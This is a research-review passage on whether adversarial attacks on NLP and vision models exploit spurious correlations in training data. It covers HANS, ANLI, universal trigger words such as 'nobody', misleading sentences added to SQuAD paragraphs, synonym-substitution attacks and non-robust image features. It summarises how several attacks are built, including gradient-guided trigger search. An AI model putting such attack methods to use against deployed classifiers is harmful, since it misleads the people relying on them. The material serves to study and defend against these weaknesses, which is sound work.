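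Lack of practice doesn't explain why BERT almost always answered "entailment", though. A model that was merely confused would make mistakes on both kinds of pair, as the crowd workers did, who got 75% right when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. HANS is therefore good evidence that BERT relies on overlap when it can't interpret a sentence, but overlap misleads BERT less often on more familiar sentences.

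### Test items written against a model

HANS tests for cues that its designers had thought of. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues instead let people search for anything that would fool a model. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If the model was wrong, other people checked that the target label was correct. The first round used BERT, and the second and third used groups of RoBERTa models that were also trained on the data from earlier rounds.

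The Adversarial NLI (ANLI) test sets contain only confirmed model errors, so the BERT model used to collect the first round scores zero on that round. An ANLI score therefore does not estimate how often a model fails on new text. During collection, 18% of the hypotheses in the first round were confirmed errors, as were 8% to 9% in the later rounds. The selection also helps explain why the two versions of BERT trained to rely less on cues scored below chance, since similar models often misclassify the same sentences.

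Selection also removes familiar cues, because the model seldom misclassifies a pair whose cue points to the right answer. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI. It scored 72% on SNLI and 62% on MNLI, but 29% to 33% on the three rounds of ANLI. But ANLI has cues of its own. When its training data were added, hypothesis-only models scored 43% to 50% on ANLI, and in the last two rounds they came within three points of a model given the whole pair.

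Many of the ANLI sentences that fooled the models didn't depend on a misleading cue. An expert who examined 500 pairs from each round found that 58% required outside facts or further reasoning, and 27% involved numbers or quantities. In one pair, the passage reports a journalist's assassination, and the hypothesis is that another person "laid waste to" him. The model answered "neutral", and the writer suspected that it hadn't learned the phrase. ANLI is the only test in this group in which people wrote against a live model, but its errors come from gaps in knowledge and reasoning as well as from cues.

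### Removing the nouns

Another approach is to delete words that a reader would need and see whether the model still answers correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models and several fine-tuned classifiers this way. Their main test removed every noun from both sentences. "A man is playing a guitar" and "The man is not playing a guitar" would become "A is playing a" and "The is not playing a", where "not" still suggests a contradiction even though the subject matter is gone.

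Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

An R of 100 means no loss of accuracy, and an R of 0 means accuracy falls to chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI data, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% without nouns. It kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, so its R was 72.

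Deleting words also pushes language models toward a single answer. With nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had a language model's scores for all possible answers, they subtracted each answer's average score across all items, then chose the answer with the highest result. This correction removes a constant preference for one label and raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. The table gives accuracy on intact text and R without nouns, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

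| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI R | ANLI accuracy | ANLI R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
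| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept much more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Grok 4.7, the only system that reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning removes the gap, because it comes from one model on 400 items per task, without the correction for answer preference. That correction raised DeepSeek's MNLI figure and might have raised Grok's. Mistral Large 3, also uncorrected, had the next smallest gap.

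The contrast fits the idea that MNLI has cues that survive the loss of nouns and ANLI has few. But ANLI's premises are also longer and full of names and facts, so deleting nouns may remove more of the information a reader needs. Cues in the hypothesis can't fully explain the contrast, because when the researchers deleted the premise, GPT-4o kept 26% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 37% on ANLI, and two other models also kept more on ANLI. Cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap, may account for some of the difference.

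### Memorisation and new test items

MNLI is old and widely copied, so language models may have been pretrained on its test pairs and may have recognised them even in damaged form. In one of three tests for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis masked a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. The model succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI, once they excluded words it could copy from the other sentence. In another test, they measured the probability that two models assigned to the rarest words in each item. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar, probably because their passages come from Wikipedia.

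The third check searched a public collection of pretraining text for the OLMo models for exact 13-word runs from the premises. It found matches for 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. If familiar source text protected a model against missing words, ANLI should have been the more robust benchmark, but it was not. Comparing items whose premises were found with items whose premises were not found also gave no sign of protection. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, when about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

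These searches would miss a paraphrased or reformatted copy of a benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made 368 new items, with most of the premises taken from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses. For 168 items they followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items paired sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 66% on the MNLI-style items and 42% on those meant to avoid the cues.

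Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). Grok 4.7 fit the pattern here, at 50% and 42%. No model could have memorised these items, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the pattern. However, the gap was only 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agreement among the eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items.

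The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no" and "never". The advantage reversed in all seven models they tested this way, which scored 42% to 59% on MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on cue-free ones. This happened because removing a negation can make a contradiction look like an entailment. For example, both guitar sentences become "man is playing guitar". Of the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contained a negation, while none of the cue-free ones did.

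The reversal confirms that small function words provide much of the evidence in MNLI-style text. But "not" is what makes the guitar sentences contradict each other, so the result doesn't show that the models use those words improperly. A perfect reader would also lose more if "not" were deleted, and a person who had to label "A is playing a" and "The is not playing a" would probably choose "contradiction" too.

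On the intact cue-free items, every model scored between 93% and 98%. The items were fairly easy, since the researchers had dropped any on which the volunteers disagreed with the intended label, and they may contain unnoticed cues. Even so, the scores are strong evidence that these models can draw inferences without the best-known cues. A model that uses a cue when the other evidence has been removed may still be able to infer from that evidence when it is present. Word removal is therefore better evidence about what a benchmark requires than about what a model can do.

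Models can also keep much of their performance on a benchmark after words are removed, even if the benchmark contains no cues. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with supporting passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after the passages were deleted. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the models had most likely learned the biology already.

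### Which correlations are spurious?

Researchers often list negation words such as "not" as spurious cues even though negation helps determine the label, which makes it unclear what "spurious" should mean. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict definition in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding a whole sentence, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. This includes "amazing" in film reviews, because the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone.

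Gardner and colleagues also modelled how such correlations arise. Suppose a writer thinks of positive and negative sentences with "amazing" equally often, but discards a negative one with probability r and starts again. Positive sentences then make up 1 / (2 − r) of the collected sentences with that word, or two-thirds if r is one-half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this share; it only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

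Their test for an artefact takes account of this. If a fraction p of the n examples containing a word have a certain label, and the fraction expected by chance is p₀, the test statistic is

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

If there are three labels and a word appears with one of them 36% of the time, its z is 0.6 in 100 examples and 5.7 in 10,000. The second value is significant even after correction for the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. Measured by PMI, the word would look almost uninformative in both cases. On SNLI, the test found significant associations for many common words, including "for" and "to" with the neutral label. Gardner and colleagues also gave a fine-tuned model one-word inputs. The probability it assigned to the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z than for words with low z. They acknowledge that a one-word input is unnatural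 and may not reflect how the model treats the word in a sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this definition treats different kinds of correlation alike. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and praise is spurious in the causal sense. It is also more likely to fail with other reviewers, who may dislike pizza but will still use "amazing" as praise.

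Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that language would rarely meet the strict standard. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and a tenth of each use negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". A review with "delicious" is then positive 90% of the time, although nobody has introduced a bias. The word would stop predicting the label only if people negated half their sentences. Even then, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse the label, so a word can matter without being correlated with the label. Eisenstein concludes that no statistic can identify spurious correlations without knowledge of the task.

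Joshi and colleagues classify the disputed cues by whether they are necessary or sufficient for the label. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. Spielberg's name is neither, while "not" and word overlap are often necessary but not sufficient. An attacker can therefore insert a director's name into almost any review without changing the correct answer. Adding "not" often does change it, so the attacker has to find a sentence in which the negation doesn't produce a contradiction. The distinction also affects the remedy. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal vectors substantially reduced its accuracy, which may partly explain why erasing cues did so much damage in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment.

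Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can be a misleading cue but doubt that balancing the data will solve the problem. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the four phrases and then misread "not very good". If pairs of words were balanced too, longer phrases could still correlate with the labels, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They also think some correlations are worth keeping, because a reader needs default assumptions when a text leaves something out, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

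The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants to classify reviews accurately. They object only to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. Even a correlation with no direct causal link can be dependable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon.

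Experiments on removing single-word correlations have had mixed results. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) generated new versions of SNLI and MNLI and used the z statistic to filter out examples that contributed to such correlations. Models trained on the filtered data did better on a range of adversarial and unfamiliar test sets. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) instead reweighted existing data to weaken thousands of single-word correlations. The trained models were still strongly biased toward the same words, and their biases toward two-word phrases got worse.

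## Do attacks on models exploit learned correlations?

In an attack study, researchers take an input that a model handles correctly and alter it until the model fails. If learned correlations cause these failures, most of the successful alterations should add or remove a cue found in the training data, and someone who knew the data but had never seen the model should be able to predict them. The same alterations should also cause other models trained on that data to fail, unlike alterations that exploit a quirk of one trained network.

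### Sentences that resemble the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) attacks models trained on SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. A model can often find it by looking for a sentence that shares words with the question and contains the right type of answer, such as a date for a "when" question. The attack adds a sentence to the paragraph that meets both conditions but answers a different question.

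A program first changes the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one and combines it with the changed question to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the real answer. The program adds each remaining sentence to the end of the paragraph in turn and keeps the one that worsens the model's answer most.

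Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between a given answer and the correct one. Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but largely because the attack counts only the worst of several answers to each question, and people occasionally make mistakes. When the program added one randomly chosen approved sentence instead, people scored 89.2 and the models about 47.

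*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, mistakenly calls these sixteen models transformer-based. Jia and Liang's study came out within weeks of the transformer, and they tested fifteen older neural networks and a logistic regression. The logistic regression lost about half its score, as the networks did on average. Some of the networks, including BiDAF, used attention to match the question with the paragraph. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader held up best, with scores of 46 and 47. Mnemonic Reader also has a layer that relates parts of the paragraph to one another, much as self-attention does. Jia and Liang suggest that this layer helped the model find all the evidence for the right answer. They did not test this, but the result gives no reason to blame self-attention.

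Good evidence suggests that word overlap misled the models. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The models also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 33% of those on which the BiDAF ensemble resisted the attack, but 12% of those on which it failed.

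But overlap is only part of the explanation. Jia and Liang also added ten-word strings of gibberish, which a search built word by word to do as much harm as possible.

| Addition to the paragraph | Average F1 of the four models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 76 |
| One approved sentence, chosen at random | 43 |
| The most harmful approved sentence | 31 |
| Gibberish made of common words | 46 |
| Gibberish made of common words and words from the question | 7 |

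Words from the question made the gibberish far more harmful, but the models lost about 30 points even when the search used only common English words.

Retraining shows that the failures depend on the training data and that a model can easily learn a new shortcut. After Jia and Liang added raw versions of the misleading sentences to BiDAF's training data, its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

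*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) later tested BERT on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences and also attributes its errors to the overlap between those sentences and the questions. It trained BERT to withstand small changes to its input vectors, computed from the gradient of the loss. This raised BERT's scores under Jia and Liang's attack, but mainly because BERT had improved on ordinary questions. Training against small changes of this kind, which Lipschitz bounds describe, evidently gives little protection against a misleading sentence.

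*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 study in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on samples from several difficult test sets. This greatly improved accuracy on the test sets built around word overlap or negation, as one would expect if the original training data had lacked counterexamples. It barely helped with misspellings, so those failures probably have another cause.

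### One word that works on any input

Jia and Liang needed a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that would mislead a model on any input, which they call universal triggers. For NLI, they put a single word in front of the hypothesis. Their search starts with the word "the", whose embedding is e, and computes g, the average gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The loss here is low when the model gives the label that the attacker wants. For any other word, with embedding e′, the quantity

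(e′ − e) · g

estimates how much the loss would change if that word took the place of "the". The search tests the 40 words with the lowest values on a batch of examples, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there.

Wallace and colleagues attacked three models trained on SNLI. They searched for attack words using gradients from two of them, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). The search had no access to the third, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which vary with a word's context. All three models use attention to match words between the two sentences in each example, but none is a transformer. The table gives their accuracy with some of the words the search found.

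| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | None | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

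With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.4% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. These predictions are errors only if the added word leaves the correct label unchanged, which is debatable for some words. For example, "Nobody a man is outdoors" is not a grammatical sentence, and a reader might reasonably take it as a denial.

To test whether the triggers were annotation artefacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label. They added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from dominating the ranking. They then looked up ten trigger words for each target label. All ten words that push a model toward contradiction were at or above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten that push it toward neutral were above the 98th. Across all three labels, 23 of the thirty triggers were above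 the 95th percentile, whereas thirty words picked at random would include about one or two.

The match was weakest for entailment, where only five of the ten words were above the 95th percentile and one was at the 22nd. The triggers for entailment also had little effect. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models' main cue for entailment was word overlap, as in HANS, and a fixed word cannot increase the overlap in every pair.

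They also ran the test in reverse, choosing words from the dataset's statistics and trying them as triggers. Three words with very high PMI for contradiction, "no", "tv" and "naked", cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8% respectively. "Tv" is the most revealing of the three because it doesn't negate anything. It probably became a cue the same way "sleeping" did. *MINIMAL* (2021), which constructs triggers without the original data, also reports that the words most informative about a class can serve as triggers.

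Counts of words and labels in SNLI predict which trigger words work, which ties the attack's success to the data. The counts would not predict this if triggers exploited a flaw in the networks unrelated to SNLI. Retraining the models with "tv" balanced across the labels would give stronger evidence, and it would also help to know how much harm an average word does.

### Triggers for reviews and questions

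An attacker can change a sentiment model's prediction by adding an opinion to the text, but this does not show that the attack exploits a learned correlation. One trigger from Arockiaraj and colleagues, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", lowered accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to about 4%, but a person who read those words before a review might also call it negative. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding sentiment words from their search. Their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" still reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced it on negative reviews from 87% to 24%.

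Fiennes is an actor's surname and Blutarsky is a character in a film comedy, so their effect seems similar to that of Spielberg's name. After removing very common words, Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "comedy" was one of the three most frequent words in the positive training sentences they examined. But a word that is frequent in positive sentences can be just as frequent in negative ones, and Wallace and colleagues did not report PMI for the sentiment triggers. The link to the training data is therefore plausible for these triggers but much less certain than for NLI.

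On SQuAD, simple word statistics explain less. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where", and searched for words to put around it at the start of the paragraph. For comparison, they made twenty random selections of words that often occur next to real answers to that type of question, and used the best one. The table shows how often BiDAF gave exactly the false answer.

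| Question type | False answer alone | With words that often surround real answers | With words found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | 14% | 26% | 48% |
| When | 29% | 29% | 44% |
| Where | 17% | 20% | 47% |
| Why | 1% | 0% | 32% |

Adding the statistically typical words to the false answer was little more effective than using the false answer alone, except on "who" questions. Shuffling the words around the false answer usually made the attack less successful, so word order also mattered. Wallace and colleagues conclude that associations between single words do not fully account for these triggers.

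A more abstract correlation may explain more of the attack's success. When each question was cut to its first word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", BiDAF gave the false answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model had learned to look for a certain type of answer in a certain kind of context, a rule that works on ordinary SQuAD questions. But cutting the questions also removed evidence that could have led the model to the right answer, so this test exaggerates its reliance on the rule.

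QANet, one of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked with these triggers, combines self-attention with convolution. Triggers made for BiDAF worked 9% to 22% of the time on QANet, depending on the type of question, and 9% to 21% of the time on a version of BiDAF that reads words character by character. These rates don't suggest that self-attention made QANet more vulnerable, although a search aimed at QANet itself might have found better triggers. Mondal and Jagtap nevertheless attribute universal triggers to the way transformers combine token embeddings, citing the sentiment result, which came from an LSTM.

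### Replacing words with synonyms

Other attacks change words already in the text. The best known is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, which needs only the model's outputs. It estimates how much each word matters by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements with similar embeddings and stops when the predicted label changes. The replacements are supposed to keep the meaning, so any change of label should be the model's mistake.

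Such attacks can succeed without any misleading correlation, although Mondal and Jagtap take their success as evidence that transformers' decisions depend on fragile statistical patterns. In 2021, Mozes and colleagues found that the substitutes in successful attacks tend to be rarer than the words they replace. If an attacker replaces "dull" with a synonym that hardly occurred in training, the model loses the evidence that "dull" provided and gets little from the synonym. Its prediction then depends on the rest of the sentence, and may be wrong because the model never learned the new word.

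A rare word can also be a misleading cue, because it may have occurred with only one label by chance. An attacker who tries dozens of synonyms is likely to find such words, so the rarity of successful substitutes fits both explanations. Counting how often each substitute occurred with each label in training, much as Wallace and colleagues did for triggers, would help to tell the explanations apart.

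Morris and colleagues in 2020 and Hauser and colleagues in 2021 objected that many of the substitutions in these attacks change the meaning of the text. For example, replacing "an inexpensive film" with "a cheap film" might lead the model to label a review negative. This would count as an error, although many readers would agree with the new label. Jia and Liang had avoided paraphrases because they thought that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. If an attack changes the label on 80 of 100 reviews but changes the meaning of half of those 80, the model has failed on only 40. A published success rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of real failures unless people have checked the altered texts. Word substitution gives the weakest evidence about correlations of any text attack, because it is often unclear whether the model was wrong and why.

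### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The most direct experiments on the question used images, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without changing what a person sees. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such attacks work by altering non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary images but reverse under a tiny change. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

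E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

so that, on average over images x, its sign agrees with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so a network has no reason to prefer the robust ones.

To test whether attacks involve useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on ordinary images, then altered each training image slightly until the network assigned it to a different class. They relabelled the altered image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

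The new network classified many clean images correctly. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real dogs. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
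| Images altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images altered toward a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every cat image was relabeled "dog", a network that learned from the visible content would label clean cats as dogs and get almost every test image wrong. The network could reach 43.7% accuracy only by learning from the invisible changes, even though the visible features led to the wrong labels.

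Gabriel Goh objected that the random version might leak visible features. An imperceptible alteration could still make a cat look very slightly more like a dog, and a network might learn from that trace because the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the random labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that this is possible but pointed out that the fixed version rules it out, because there the visible content is strongly tied to the wrong label and a slight trace of the right one could not outweigh it.

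Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They built images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on these images produced a more robust network. In a CIFAR-10 replication reported in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training on the filtered images prevented many failures under weak attacks but almost none under stronger ones. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range, accuracy was 3.7% after training on ordinary images and 42.2% after training on the filtered ones. At 8/255, accuracy was only 2.0% with the filtered images, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

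The remaining failures may still involve features. Crawford and colleagues examined the successful attacks on the network trained on filtered images and found that most appeared to use non-robust features. Either the filter had not removed them all, or the network had built new ones from what was left.

### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Ilyas and colleagues showed that attacks can exploit useful features, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that do not. Each step of the attack changes the image to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classify it correctly. A pattern that predicts the label should affect all the networks, so this procedure leaves mostly changes that affect only the targeted network.

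These attacks fooled their target on 98.6% of images, almost as often as the standard method. But they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on the standard attacks classified 23.7% of clean images correctly. One trained on the new attacks classified only 2.5% correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

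In a second demonstration, Nakkiran used a task with no fragile patterns, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran mislabelled 10% of the 10,000 training images and trained a network until it fitted almost all of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its answer on nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the mislabelled images and not from any correlation.

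Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial failures can have other causes, and give Nakkiran's attacks as an example. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that the dataset is the only cause, or that attacks cannot exploit bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile features would remain. They also accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these features, so evidence that the data is a cause does not rule out the architecture as another.

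Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They used networks trained on labels to build one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three with tasks that need no labels, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. To score each network, they trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors and divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. On a harder set with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13.

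Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one method of training than to real properties of the images. Attacks on networks trained with labels transferred well between three convolutional designs but poorly to networks trained on other tasks, even when the design was the same. This is consistent with the claim that learned correlations cause adversarial failures, since a shortcut relies on a correlation too. But it shows that the correlation is less general than the word "feature" suggests, and that changing the training task may matter more than changing the architecture.

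### How large a share correlations explain

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many ordinary attacks exploit features and how many exploit quirks of one network. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they ran the original and altered images through four other networks of the same design, trained from different starting points, and calculated how far the networks' average prediction moved. On their scale, 0 means the prediction did not move, and 1 means it moved as far as it does between a clean image of one class and a clean image of the other. They call attacks with low scores bugs. The table shows the share of bugs under a loose and a strict cut-off.

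| Largest change per pixel | Network's accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.10 | Attacks scoring below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 23.1% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 14.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks, and features account for nearly all of the strongest. The exact share at low strength depends heavily on the cut-off. The method also assumes that whatever fools all five networks is a pattern in the data. Networks of the same design could share a weakness caused by that design, and this method would count it as a feature. The relabelling experiment is better evidence on that point, because a new network could not have learned to classify clean images from a weakness unrelated to the labels.

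The two kinds of weakness also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters shift slightly. At 1/255, the share of bugs under the loose cut-off fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the size of the change an attacker needed to manipulate the features stayed the same. Adversarial training made it about four times as large.

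These shares describe only the attacks that a particular method tends to find. At 8/255, almost none of the standard attacks were bugs, yet Nakkiran's method found a bug-like attack for almost every image at the same strength, on a similar network. Most images can therefore be attacked in both ways. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which training has shaped around predictive patterns, so they usually find features first. A network that no longer relied on fragile correlations could still be vulnerable to bug-like attacks.

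Jia and Liang's results allow a similar comparison for text, since they tested the additions chosen for each of their four main models on the other three. The misleading sentences lowered the average score to 31 on the model they were chosen for and to 36 on the others, so they mostly exploited a weakness that the models shared. The gibberish lowered the average score to 7 on its target model but only to 51 on the others. More than half of its effect was therefore specific to one model, even though it contained words from the question.

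How much correlations in the data explain depends on the attack. They explain most of the successful one-word triggers in NLI, where word counts predicted which words would work, and probably most of the damage from misleading sentences in reading comprehension. They explain a smaller part of the effect of gibberish found by automated search, and an unknown part of the effect of synonym attacks. For images, they explain about a third of successful attacks when the permitted change is small, rising to nearly all of them as it grows.

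## Is attention the cause? Evidence from inside the network

Word counts in SNLI predicted that "nobody" would mislead classifiers, but they don't show whether attention made those classifiers easier to mislead. Researchers can test this by altering the attention inside a trained model or by comparing models with different kinds of attention, or none.

Altering a trained model needs care, because switching off all its attention would stop "dull" as well as "Spielberg" from affecting a review's label. A change to attention that removed the errors without reducing accuracy on ordinary reviews would be more informative.

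### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

The easiest approach is to read the attention weights without changing anything. However, a classifier giving most of its attention to a director's name does not prove that the name decided the label. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on sentiment analysis, NLI, question answering and other tasks. Their main models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top, rather than transformers.

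"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Another measure was the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. In a recurrent network trained on IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient measure was about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. The correlation was probably lower in the recurrent network because such a network mixes information between words before attention weighs them, as the earlier layers of a transformer also do.

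Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but a very different set that highlighted "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that it is misleading to explain the prediction by pointing to the words with the most attention.

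In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had computed separately for each text and inserted into an already trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the original ones than Jain and Wallace's had.

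They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights were also better on two of the other three datasets and tied on the third. Learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful, even if other weights could have led to the same prediction.

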